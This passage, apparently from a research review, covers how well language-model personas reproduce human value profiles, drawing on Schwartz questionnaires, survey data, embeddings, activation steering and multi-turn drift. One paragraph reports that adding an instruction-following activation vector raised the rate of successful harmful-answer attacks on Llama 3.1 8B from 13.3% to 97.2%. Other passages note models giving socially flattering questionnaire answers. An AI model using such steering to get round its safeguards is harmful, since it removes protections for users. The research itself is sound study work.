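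Recognisable items would also make it easier for a model to give answers that make it look good, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. Without a persona, Qwen 3 235B gave benevolence the highest possible score, 6.00, and power the lowest, 1.00. Few people would give such extreme scores, but most also rank benevolence above power, so the order alone does not show this bias.

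Song and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised questionnaire scores for socially approved values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons. Scores for the same values and traits based on reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning also made answers within each value more consistent on the original PVQ items, but not on the rewritten ones. Some of the kindness that models report on questionnaires seems to come from training them to be pleasant assistants, and it seems to carry over unevenly to what they write.

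### The effect of a persona

How the model answers as someone else matters most for simulation. Song and colleagues gave seven of the models eight simple personas, such as a man, a left-wing person or someone over 80. They compared how each persona changed the model's profile with how that group's values differ in the ESS. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

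| Persona | 40-item PVQ | 21-item PVQ | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University or above | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

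On the PVQ, most personas moved the model's answers in the right direction, especially for age and politics. But relative to the spread of the model's own profile, the shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences.

On average, the shifts in reply probabilities don't match how the real groups differ from the average European, and Song and colleagues call the shifts incoherent. Their detailed figures suggest that the models reacted to having a persona at all, and hardly to which persona it was. The left-wing and right-wing personas both made benevolent, universalist and self-directed replies more likely and security-minded replies less likely. The cosine similarity between these two shifts is about 0.93, and between the male and female shifts about 0.92. Since left and right differ from the average European in roughly opposite ways, a shift that is the same for both has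 to match one and miss the other.

This result is harder to dismiss than the mismatch between profiles, because it comes from comparing the same replies with and without a persona, which largely cancels out differences in length. Han and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4o rate the replies instead of measuring its probabilities. They compared its personas with 37,498 ESS respondents. The male persona scored 0.58 higher on tradition than the female one, whereas women in the ESS score 0.11 higher than men. Security scores rise steadily with age among Europeans, but not among GPT-4o's personas.

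Both studies used the same 520 replies, so the items may share the blame. The replies come from an assistant giving advice, and a left-wing and a right-wing pensioner might well give the same advice about a quarrel between friends. Even so, a researcher who has checked her personas with the PVQ cannot assume that they will sound different in conversation. (Whether they act on the values they state is a further question.)

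### Inferring values from free text

If the aim is to study conversation, it makes sense to measure the conversation itself. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, developed a tool for this called Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). It works on any text, by a person or a model:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks the text into short statements that each make sense alone and reveal something the author cares about.
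2. A second model, ValueLlama, judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value. Ye and colleagues made it by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on texts labelled with values.
3. If the statement is relevant, its score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it.
4. The author's score for the value is the average over all relevant statements.

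In one example, a schoolboy finds some money and hands it to a police officer. An older method, which counts words from a dictionary of values, records this as power because of the word "money", while GPV records it as benevolence.

ValueLlama correctly judged whether a statement was relevant to a value for 90.0% of test items, and whether it supported or opposed the value for 91.5%, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. Ye and colleagues then applied GPV to 791 blogs. In 86.6% of cases, the score of a single statement agreed with its author's overall score for that value. But the average scores were clearly positive for nine of the ten values, among both men and women. If nearly all authors support nearly all the values, a statement will usually agree with an author's overall score even if someone else wrote it.

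The scores correlated only weakly with the dictionary method's, at 0.04 to 0.09 for each of the four higher-order groups of values. With 791 blogs, a correlation below about 0.07 is hard to tell from chance. Ye and colleagues count these results as support because the correlations have the expected signs. The dictionary may well be the less accurate method, but the bloggers never took a values questionnaire, so nobody knows which method came closer to their values.

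GPV looks better than questionnaires for language models. Across 17 models, its scores roughly followed the value circle. Questionnaire scores correlated positively for almost every pair of values, as they would if some models agreed with more items than others, and centring the scores did not produce the circle either. GPV scores also predicted which models were safer with 85.6% accuracy, against 56.7% for questionnaires. But this comparison favoured GPV, because its scores for this test were based on the models' replies to prompts from the same project that supplied the safety ratings, and those replies gave direct evidence of how the models handle dangerous requests.

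The neat circle may come from ValueLlama rather than from the models being tested. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama learned how values relate to each other and that this makes its scores coherent. If it has learned that people who love novelty tend to dislike conformity, it may score a sentence that expresses only a love of novelty as also showing some dislike of conformity. A researcher who used GPV to test whether her simulated population has a human value structure could then find a structure that ValueLlama introduced. She can guard against this by running text from real people through the same tool and checking whether the simulated texts give a different result.

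### The case for the questionnaire

The PVQ's decisive advantage is the human data available from the European Social Survey (ESS). Researchers can directly compare the answers of simulated Poles, for example, with those of real ones. Value Portrait and GPV have no human data on that scale.

The complaints about questionnaires also matter less when the goal is to simulate survey answers. Human respondents can see what many of the items are about too, and the survey still works. A simulated respondent who recognises the item and answers as the assigned person would is doing what the researcher wants. Song and colleagues' evidence is fairly encouraging, since their personas mostly moved the PVQ answers in the right direction, though too far.

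The PVQ is a much weaker check when the prompt describes the person's values. If a prompt says that a woman values power, and an item describes someone who wants to be in charge, the model can get the answer right by matching the two sentences. A harder test would use questions that do not resemble the prompt. Some WVS waves included a Schwartz scale, so a researcher can build the prompt from a real person's value scores and see whether the model predicts that person's views on religion, immigration or trust.

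## Can a prompt give a model a coherent set of human values?

Prompting a model to prioritize one value usually shifts its answers about other values too, in roughly the pattern that the value circle predicts. If the prompt describes someone who obeys all rules, the model also tends to rate tradition higher and excitement lower, though the prompt mentions neither. The answers are coherent in that one person might have given them all. But coherent answers do not guarantee a varied population, and a model may be able to produce them from similarities in word meaning alone.

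### Anchoring on one value

Rozen and colleagues gave the 57-item PVQ to six models: GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each model filled in the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts:

- a plain prompt, with only the questionnaire's instructions
- a value anchor, which adds "Answer as a person that is" and a short description of one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws"
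- a random age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character sketch of two or three sentences that the model itself had written
- a title and surname, drawn from five ethnic groups

They then mapped how the values correlated across the 300 runs and compared this map with the one for people in 49 cultural groups. The table shows the distance that remained after Procrustes alignment, where 0 would mean identical maps. These runs used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at 0 a model gives practically the same answer every time.

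| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Age, job, hobby | Character sketch | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | no result | 0.16 | no result | 0.31 | 0.23 |

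The value anchor came closest to the human map in every model. At a temperature of 0.7, though, GPT-4 did equally well with character sketches (0.22 for both), and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with ages, jobs and hobbies (0.15, against 0.17 with the value anchor).

The plain prompt was bound to do badly, because three hundred runs of one prompt differ only by chance, and there is no reason to expect chance differences to form a circle. The plain prompt also led GPT-4 to rank the nineteen values strangely. It put obeying rules first and caring for close people 18th, whereas people put caring for close people first and obeying rules 16th.

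Adding names to the prompt fixed the ranking of values but added little variety. In Rozen and colleagues' detailed results, when GPT-4 answered under 300 different names at temperature 0, six of the nineteen values had exactly the same average score. GPT-4 probably gave all six the same high marks under most of the names.

With the value anchor, all six models still rated power over others lower than people do, even though some of the runs told the model to prize power. The centred average for power was −2.14 in both GPT-4 and Gemini, compared with −1.40 for people. Anchoring therefore arranged the values in the right order around the circle but did not remove the models' general tendency to rate power low, a weakness the maps do not show.

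### Why the neighbours rise

To see how anchoring works, Rozen and colleagues listed the nineteen values in their order around the circle, starting from the anchored value, and averaged the scores at each position across all anchors. The anchored value scored highest. Scores fell with distance from the anchor, reached their lowest point near the opposite side of the circle, and then rose again. The curve looked like a sine wave in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

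A little trigonometry explains why such a curve produces the circle. Suppose each value sits at an angle θ, the prompt anchors on the value at angle φ, and the model's scores follow a perfect wave:

score = a + b · cos(θ − φ)

Here a is the value's usual score and b is the strength of the anchor's effect. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between any two values across the whole set of runs is

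correlation = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

Values at the same point on the circle have a correlation of 1, values a quarter of the circle apart have a correlation of 0, and opposite values have a correlation of −1. These correlations don't depend on a or b, so the map will be a perfect circle even if the average score for power is far too low or the anchors barely change the scores.

The high score for the anchored value means little, because the prompt nearly states the answer. The scores for the eighteen values the prompt does not mention are more informative.

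Prompts that negate a value are informative for the same reason. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince (2026) gave GPT-4o mini either three words that fit a value (such as freedom, creativity and independence for self-direction) or three that negate it. They did this for ten values and added a neutral persona, which made 21 personas, and ran each one 300 times.

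Every prompt for a value raised that value compared with the neutral persona, and every prompt against a value lowered it. Personas prompted against stimulation and self-direction answered much like those prompted for conformity, tradition and security. Those prompted against benevolence and universalism resembled the power persona. So even when the prompt only said what the person was not like, the model's answers reflected the values on the opposite side of the circle.

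Security was the exception when Hyland and colleagues compared centred scores with the human median. The persona prompted for security did not score above the median on societal security, and the persona prompted against it still scored above the median on personal security. Centring may explain the second result. If the negative words lowered the persona's answers to most items, its security score could fall a long way and still be high relative to its other scores.

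Their tests of question format suggest that studies using different formats may not be comparable. When GPT-4o mini, without any value prompt, answered the whole questionnaire at once, 16 of the 19 values reached a Cronbach's alpha of 0.6. When it answered each item in a separate prompt, none did, because nothing connected one answer in a run to the next. The format also changed the average scores. Societal security scored 2.6 points higher on the six-point scale when the model answered the items in a continuing conversation than when it answered them separately, a larger shift than many persona prompts produce.

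### From ten types to a population

A researcher who wants to simulate a population has to decide how many respondents should get each value prompt. Yehudai and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in seven open models, the newest from 2025: Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, and Qwen3 235B. They asked the models over five million questions in all. They wrote one prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values, giving its name and a description of about a sentence, and ran each prompt 100 times per task.

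The shares are based on the estimate that 53% of people have no dominant value. The table shows how each method handles a value dominant in 10% of people, and how similar the resulting value map was to the human one on average (100 means identical).

| Method | What happens to the 53% | Share of runs for this value | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | Ignores human shares altogether | 10% | 79.4 |
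| Normalised | Leaves them out and scales up the rest | 21.3% | 80.9 |
| Spread evenly | Divides them equally among the ten values | 15.3% | 81.8 |
| Unprompted | Uses runs without a value prompt | 10% | 82.8 |
| Model-specific | Weights each value by how human-like the model's answers are under its prompt | Varies | 78.8 |

The unprompted method did best on average and in six of the seven models. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that a model without a value prompt is the best stand-in for a person without a dominant value. This makes some sense, because each value prompt pushes one value to the top, and a population made only of such runs would contain only people with a dominant value. Unprompted runs have no such emphasis, and mixing them in probably softens conflicts that would otherwise be too regular.

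The evidence for this is weak, though. The normalised and unprompted methods use the same proportions among the ten values, so the unprompted runs account for only 1.9 of the 3.4 points gained over equal mixing. Yehudai and colleagues also took the 53% from a Hungarian figure they misread, and they did not try the overall figure of about 30%. Since the mix worked with the wrong share, it may simply suit the models.

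The choice of model also mattered more than the mixing method. Yehudai and colleagues' averages range from 74.5 (GPT-OSS 20B) to 86.7 (Mixtral) across the seven models, but differ by only 4 points across the five methods. They nevertheless say that the mixing method plays the more substantial role.

### The right correlations without the right variety

These results all concern correlations, and a population can have the right correlations even if it contains very few kinds of people. The experiment by Rozen and colleagues happens to show this. It combined about twenty anchors with two versions of the questionnaire, one for men and one for women, giving about forty prompts. At temperature 0, the 300 runs could therefore have contained only about forty different sets of answers. Yet Gemini's map was as close to the human one (0.11) as it was at temperature 0.7, where runs of the same prompt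 could differ.

Random sampling does not make the answers vary much either. Hyland and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and their statistics allow a rough estimate of how much the runs of one persona differed. They compared each persona with the human median using a t-test, in which t is the gap between the two divided by s/√300, where s is the standard deviation of the runs. For a typical value, t was about 170, so the gap was about ten times the standard deviation. The gap cannot exceed five points on a six-point scale, so the standard deviation was at most half a point and probably much less. Three hundred people who all prize achievement would almost certainly differ more than that, if only because people answer questionnaires less carefully than GPT-4o mini does.

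The missing variety is mostly in how people combine values. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten values, and single-value prompts favour only ten of them, all of which follow the circle. A devout sculptor who puts tradition first and self-direction second, for example, matches none of these ten rankings, and no mix of the ten prompts will produce her profile. The same is true of nearly everyone else whose profile does not follow the circle.

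The obvious remedy is to specify all ten values at once. *From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to do this, by training models instead of relying on a prompt. The researchers grouped 54,763 ESS respondents with similar profiles into 100 clusters, added the average profiles of 28 countries, and trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small model Meta released in 2023, for each of the 128 profiles.

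The training had two exercises, both based on a collection of arguments that people had labelled with the values each one expressed. In one, the copy learned to write "I would say" before an argument if all of the argument's values scored at least 3 out of 6 in the profile, and "I would not say" otherwise. In the other, it learned to rate its own similarity to an argument, with the profile's scores as the correct answers.

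Kang and colleagues compared these copies with models that had the ten scores and their definitions in a prompt. When the models filled in the PVQ, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 (the square root of the reported squared error) was 0.18 for the trained copies, 0.43 for LLaMA 7B with the prompt, and 0.38 for the May 2023 version of ChatGPT with the prompt. So models of that time followed a list of ten scores badly, and training helped a great deal.

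Training helped less with anything beyond the questionnaire. When the models predicted each group's answers to other ESS questions, about politics, trust and well-being, the typical errors were 0.31, 0.37 and 0.41. An error of 0.31 is nearly a third of the scale, and guessing the middle of every scale might have done about as well, because group averages rarely lie near the ends. In a test of everyday behaviour, the trained copies had barely less squared error than the prompted LLaMA (0.071 against 0.073). That test included no data on human behaviour and relied on the assumption that people act on a value exactly as often as their score for it suggests.

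Yehudai and colleagues tried another way to convey a whole profile, which was to show the model a completed PVQ. They then checked how well the links between values and behaviour matched those in people, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The average was 41.5 with the completed questionnaire and 59.0 with the ordinary value prompt. GPT-OSS 120B managed slightly better with the questionnaire than with the prompt (67.6 against 65.6), but Qwen3 235B dropped to 16.8, so a researcher would have to check each model before relying on this method. (The completed questionnaires came from value-prompted models and the profiles of Kang and colleagues were group averages, so neither study shows how well a model follows the profile of one real person.)

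### Could the circle come from the meaning of the words?

The circle may have a simpler explanation. The model could be rating each questionnaire item by how close its meaning is to the prompt, without representing anything like a person who has priorities. For example, "having an exciting life" is close in meaning to wanting a good time and far from obeying all rules. If similarities in meaning alone arrange the items in a circle, this matching is enough to reproduce it.

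Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested whether the words are arranged that way. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Nobody answered any questions in this study, and no prompt described a person. The procedure was short:

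1. They computed an embedding for each of the 57 items of the revised PVQ, averaging the male and female versions.
2. They subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one. The items share so much wording ("It is important to her") that without this step they all look alike, and hardly any pair comes out as opposed.
3. They calculated how similar the nineteen values were to each other and drew the map as they would for human answers.

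With the best embedding model, the similarities within the 171 pairs of values correlated at 0.74 with those in human data from 49 countries, which accounts for 55% of the variation. After alignment, the two dimensions of the map matched the human ones at 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The items for each value were slightly more consistent with each other than in people's answers, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.70.

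The subtraction in the second step works much like centring and makes some negative similarities inevitable. But it does not determine which values end up opposite each other, so it cannot explain the match. Memorisation might explain part of the match, because the questionnaire is freely available online and the embedding model may have learned from pages that list the items under their values. Pellert and colleagues think this is not a crucial issue, since they told the model nothing about the theory, but that does not rule out memorisation.

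The matches of 0.88 and 0.82 correspond to a distance of very roughly 0.3 on the scale Rozen and colleagues used, assuming they standardised their maps in the usual way. This makes word meaning a useful baseline. The value anchor does better in all six models, with distances of 0.10 to 0.23, but names and character sketches often do not. Researchers who report that a simulated population "reproduces the value circle" should therefore also report how well the questionnaire's wording alone reproduces it.

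One of Yehudai and colleagues' own results fits the word-matching explanation. When their prompts named a value without describing it, the expected conflicts between values appeared less consistently. A model that matches words would have had fewer words to match. However, this is weak evidence, because a word like "universalism" also tells an ordinary reader less than a description does.

A model can legitimately rely on word meaning. The words probably have these relations partly because people who talk about adventure tend to talk less about obedience, and a model that has picked this up has learned something true about people. The practical worry is that word matching would fail when the link between a value and an attitude or action is not obvious from the wording.

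### The evidence from behaviour questionnaires

The best argument against the word-matching explanation is that value prompts also change answers to questions that are not about values. Yehudai and colleagues gave their simulated populations five questionnaires of this kind. For each questionnaire, they calculated the correlation between every value and every behaviour, did the same with published human results, and then correlated the two sets of correlations. A score of 1 would mean that values and behaviour are related in the same pattern in models and people. The table shows results for the mix that includes unprompted runs.

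| Questionnaire | Human comparison | Average of seven models | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game: keep 15 shekels, or give them up for a partner and a good cause | 46 Israeli business students | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Everyday behaviour: how often people do 85 things | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Personality: the "Big Five" traits | 246 Israeli psychology students | 0.64 | 0.64 |
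| Donations: how likely people are to give to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 donors in Australia and the United States | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Prosociality: how often people help, share and comfort | 585 young Italians | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The highest score, for the charity game, is among the least reliable. With 46 students, each correlation in the human data has a standard error of about 0.15, and the game yields only one or two answers to correlate with the ten values. The significance tests don't account for this uncertainty because they resample only the models' answers.

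Prosociality, at the other end of the table, has a similar problem. Its average was 0.39, and Llama 3 8B scored −0.04. But prosociality is a single overall score, so the comparison rests on about ten pairs of correlations. With ten pairs, chance alone gives a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in twenty, so we can conclude very little from the average.

The everyday behaviours give plenty of data, but they are a poor test of whether a model is only matching words, because psychologists wrote them to express Schwartz's values. A model could link most of them to the right prompt by meaning alone.

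The personality results are the most convincing. Five traits and ten values make fifty pairs, too many for a correlation of 0.64 to be luck, and psychologists developed the trait questionnaire separately from the theory of values. As research on people would suggest, the models also agreed more with conservative statements when given prompts for conservation and self-enhancement values than when given prompts for openness and self-transcendence.

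Value prompts also affect a model's answers outside the values questionnaire. It is still unclear whether this effect goes beyond similarity in word meaning, since "open-minded" is close to "independent thought". One test would be to run the behaviour items through the embedding method of Pellert and colleagues and see how much of the human pattern it predicts. If it predicted the links with personality as well as the prompted models do, the prompts would explain little beyond word meaning.

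Even a perfect score would not show that the simulated people vary realistically. The models answered the values and behaviour questionnaires in separate runs, so the correlations come from differences between prompts, not between respondents with the same prompt. Equal mixing scored slightly higher on behaviour than the mix with unprompted runs (an average of 0.61 against 0.60), so the more human-like proportions did not help.

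### What a value prompt does inside a model

Another way to go beyond questionnaires is to look at the model's internal activity. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers (3,584 in Qwen 2.5 7B). In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared these numbers when a model was prompted to express a value and when it expressed the value unprompted. They worked mainly with three small open models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

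They took 26,334 real messages from users and had the models answer them with and without a prompt to prioritise a value. GPT-4o mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value. For each condition, they calculated

value vector = average activity when the answer expresses the value − average activity when it does not

This gives each value two vectors, one prompted and one unprompted. Because the vectors partly overlap, Han, Lim and colleagues separated the shared component from the components unique to each.

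The shared part seems to represent the meaning of the value. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the neurons that contribute to the shared part of security respond to risk and safety in general, not just to particular words. The shared parts of the ten values also form a rough circle, while the parts that differ do not. This circle cannot settle the dispute about word meaning, because a model that only knew what the words meant might well arrange the values in the same way.

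The vectors do affect what the model does, however. Adding the unprompted vector to Qwen 2.5 7B's activity while it answered the PVQ in English raised the target value's score by 1.86 points on average, and adding the prompted vector raised it by 2.44. In text-based games, the power vector increased power-seeking and the benevolence vector reduced it. These effects are harder to explain by a resemblance between questions and prompts.

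When Han, Lim and colleagues removed the overlap, the unprompted vector lost most of its effect on the PVQ, raising scores by only 0.23 points, but the prompted one still raised them by 1.31. The prompt's added effect was similar for all ten values and looks like a general push to follow instructions. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 13.3% to 97.2% on one standard test, although it has nothing to do with harm or any particular value.

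This could help explain why models so often exaggerate the personas they are prompted with. The prompt activates the model's idea of the value and also makes the model more likely to show that it is complying. The effect was visible when the models discussed dilemmas. The prompted vector for achievement produced words like "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the unprompted one produced "work", "project" and "high". Answers with the unprompted vectors were also slightly more varied, with 36% of their two-word sequences distinct, compared with 34% for the prompted ones. With the overlap removed, the figures were 40% and 20%.

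Answers generated without added vectors were also less varied when the prompt asked the model to hold a value than when it did not. A simulated person prompted to value achievement is more likely to talk about achievement itself, whereas real people who care about achievement mostly talk about their work.

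## Do agents keep to their assigned values when they talk and act?

In a discussion, an agent has to express its assigned values while talking about something else, without being asked about them directly, and keep expressing them when others argue back. It may never take on the assigned profile, or it may take it on and lose it later. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, measured both failures and found that the first was far more common.

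### A society drawn from the World Values Survey

Atif and colleagues based their personas on about 1,200 real people from eight cultural regions who answered the seventh wave of the WVS. They used each person's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map to classify the persona as traditional, balanced or secular on one axis and survival-minded, balanced or self-expressive on the other. A 100-word biography added details such as country, religion, family, work and income. They also randomly assigned each persona one of four communication styles, which combined high or low persuasiveness with high or low openness to other views.

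Personas from different cultures then met in pairs to discuss a claim related to their occupation. For example, farmers discussed limits on irrigation, students the cost of university, and pensioners the retirement age. The 3,895 conversations covered 15 topics and averaged about ten turns, and each persona took part in about six conversations. Replies were limited to 30 words. Before each reply, the model estimated the other persona's values and chose whether to adapt, maintain or defend its own position. After each conversation, the model summarised what the persona had argued and how the exchange might have affected the persona's values. This summary was added to the prompts for later conversations.

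Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each persona's conversations and gave the persona one of five labels on each axis. On the traditional-secular axis, the labels were strongly traditional, leaning traditional, balanced, leaning secular and strongly secular. The judge labeled each persona once from its first two conversations and once from its whole history. Under strict scoring, a traditional persona counts as faithful only if the judge labels it strongly or leaning traditional. Lenient scoring also accepts "balanced".

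A persona counts as drifting if its position over the whole history differs from its position in the first two conversations, so one that starts in the wrong position and stays there counts as stable.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful at the start, strict | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Faithful at the start, lenient | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Drifted later, strict | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
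| Drifted later, lenient | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Without demographic details (82 personas): faithful, strict | 71.0% | 68.3% | 39.0% |
| Without demographic details (82 personas): drifted, strict | 3.7% | 4.9% | 8.5% |

In all three models, more than half of the personas failed the strict test from the start, and few changed afterwards. None of the three was among the best models of its time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Gemma 4 E4B is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

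### Moderates do worst

Lenient scoring, which also accepts agents the judge labelled "balanced", added only 2.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that few of its agents failed by merely toning down their assigned values. Many of the failures were personas who were supposed to be in the middle. Depending on the model, the odds of failure were about 7 to 29 times higher for personas in the middle of the survival axis than for those with survival values.

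The scoring probably explains part of this. Atif and colleagues do not say how they score a persona assigned to the middle, but presumably only "balanced" counts. Such a persona would then have to get one label out of five, while a traditional persona can get either of two, or any of three under lenient scoring.

The prompt probably explains part of this too. It includes views for a traditional persona to defend but very few for a balanced one, even though the real person may have firm views that point in different directions. A man who cares deeply about God and accepts abortion could end up in the middle of the first axis, and the model couldn't infer either view from the label "balanced".

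These failures change the make-up of the simulated society. In the sample, 19.8% of personas were balanced on both axes. By the end, the judge rated 13.0% as balanced for GPT-4o, 7.7% for Gemini and 6.6% for Gemma. The share who were both traditional and survival-minded rose from 10.3% to 18.4% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. Some combinations that were rare in the sample, including secular personas with survival values, also became more common, so the shift was not towards a single type.

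In Atif and colleagues' study, at most 6.4% of personas moved after the first two conversations, so most of the distortion must already have been there. This seems to contradict their claim that repeated interactions can distort a population in this way.

Personas talked more alike in some models than in others. Atif and colleagues labelled each reply by what it does, such as agreeing, giving an opinion or asking for a fact, and compared the mix of labels between personas. The average similarity was 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Gemma, on a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-4o's score was higher than that of a set of real human discussions. Within a single topic, GPT-4o's conversations were about as similar in content as people's.

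### Persuasion and demographic details

Personas told to be persuasive but not receptive failed most often. Their odds of failure were 3.3 times as high in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma, and 5.0 times as high in GPT-4o, apparently compared with personas told to be both. This is one of the study's more reliable results, because the styles were assigned at random, regardless of a persona's country or values.

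Atif and colleagues suspect that telling a model to persuade makes it fall back on generic arguments. Or the agents may have adapted their arguments to their listeners, since the prompt made them estimate the other person's values before each reply. A secular agent trying to convince a religious farmer might appeal to family and faith, and the judge would then label it traditional.

Removing the demographic details and leaving only the assigned values in the prompt seemed to help a great deal. Strict faithfulness rose by 27 points for GPT-4o, 24 for Gemini and 7 for Gemma. With 82 personas, the margin of error is about 10 points, so chance could explain Gemma's gain but not the other two.

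But the comparison is unfair. Atif and colleagues compared the 82 personas with the full sample instead of running the same 82 with and without demographic details. They chose the 82 to cover all combinations of values evenly, which should leave fewer moderates than in the full sample, and moderates fail most often. The judge's prompt also included details about the persona. Despite an instruction not to rely on stereotypes, these details could lead the judge to rate a devout villager, for example, as more traditional than her words suggest. Demographic details may well interfere with assigned values, but the true effect could be much smaller than 27 points.

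### Could anyone have recovered the values?

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is not very reliable. Two people labelled 40 of the conversations, and Atif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.41 with the two people together, 0.67 with one of them and 0.35 with the other. GPT-5.2, the other model considered as a judge, scored only 0.10, so a different judge might have produced quite different percentages. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their figures as approximate and rely on the contrast between early failure and later drift.

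The topics are also a problem, because none of the 15 is about God, abortion, trust or the other subjects that define the cultural map. Many are about livelihoods, such as crop prices, unemployment benefits, automation and pensions. Anyone discussing them will talk about economic security, which the judge's instructions list as a survival value. That could explain why the largest shift in all three models was from traditional and balanced to traditional and survival-minded.

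The topics cannot fully explain the shift, because GPT-4o moved far fewer personas in this direction than the other two models did on the same topics. It also reached 71% faithfulness on these topics when the prompt contained little besides the values.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody ran the same test on people, so we don't know whether Atif and colleagues' 44% is poor or close to the best anyone could do. If a real Nigerian farmer discussed irrigation twice, a judge would have to work out his position on the cultural map from about ten replies of at most 30 words each.

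Research on real conversations suggests that the highest accuracy possible when inferring people's values from text is well below 100%. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a chatbot for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. A language model then used these chats to predict each person's answers to the 57-item PVQ. The model had far more text per person than the judge did, but its predictions matched people's own answers only moderately, overestimating self-direction and underestimating tradition.

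People also express different values to different listeners. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and used a model to infer the values each person expressed in each relationship. With these profiles, the odds of identifying which relationship a new conversation came from were twice those of guessing. The differences between relationships also tended to match what participants had reported before seeing any results. So an agent whose talk always matched its survey profile would be more consistent than a real person.

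### Does a persona fade over time?

Earlier work found much more instability. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested whether a conversation about an unrelated subject changes the values a persona reports. They had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or 50 real-world figures. Each model first exchanged a few messages about grammar, poetry, history, chess or a joke, and then answered the 40-item PVQ in character. The researchers calculated two kinds of stability:

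- Rank-order stability compares characters. If Gandalf scores higher on benevolence than Gollum after a chat about chess, he should also do so after a chat about poetry.
- Ipsative stability compares the values of one character. If Gandalf ranks benevolence above power after one chat, he should also do so after another.

The most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had a rank-order correlation of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real-world figures. For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite long-term studies of people, which found correlations of 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28. The order of the simulated characters therefore changed more after a short chat about chess than the order of real people did over eight years of early adulthood. Some of this instability may be noise, because the models' answers were partly random and the order of the answer options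 varied.

As the chat before the questionnaire grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order correlation for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.15, while its ipsative stability stayed high. Noise does not explain this drop, because each character still had a clear order of values, but those orders became increasingly alike across characters. A researcher who checked only whether each agent was consistent with itself would miss this form of collapse.

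Other studies also found that personas fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In another, instructions to debate made personas less stable. A common explanation, set out in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the original instruction has less influence as the conversation grows.

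Atif and colleagues probably found little drift because their set-up largely avoids this problem. The full persona description came before every reply, the conversations were short, and summaries replaced the old transcripts. The prompt also included the statement that values are deeply ingrained and change only slowly. Their measure also makes drift hard to detect, because it compares the first two conversations with a full history that includes them, and the judge rated those conversations and the full history in a single pass. Frequent reminders may be a good way to keep an agent stable, but these results give little evidence of how an agent would behave in one long conversation without them.

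### The value–action gap

People often act against their stated values, for example by flying on holiday while worrying about the climate. Psychologists call this the value–action gap. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) looked for it in seven language models.

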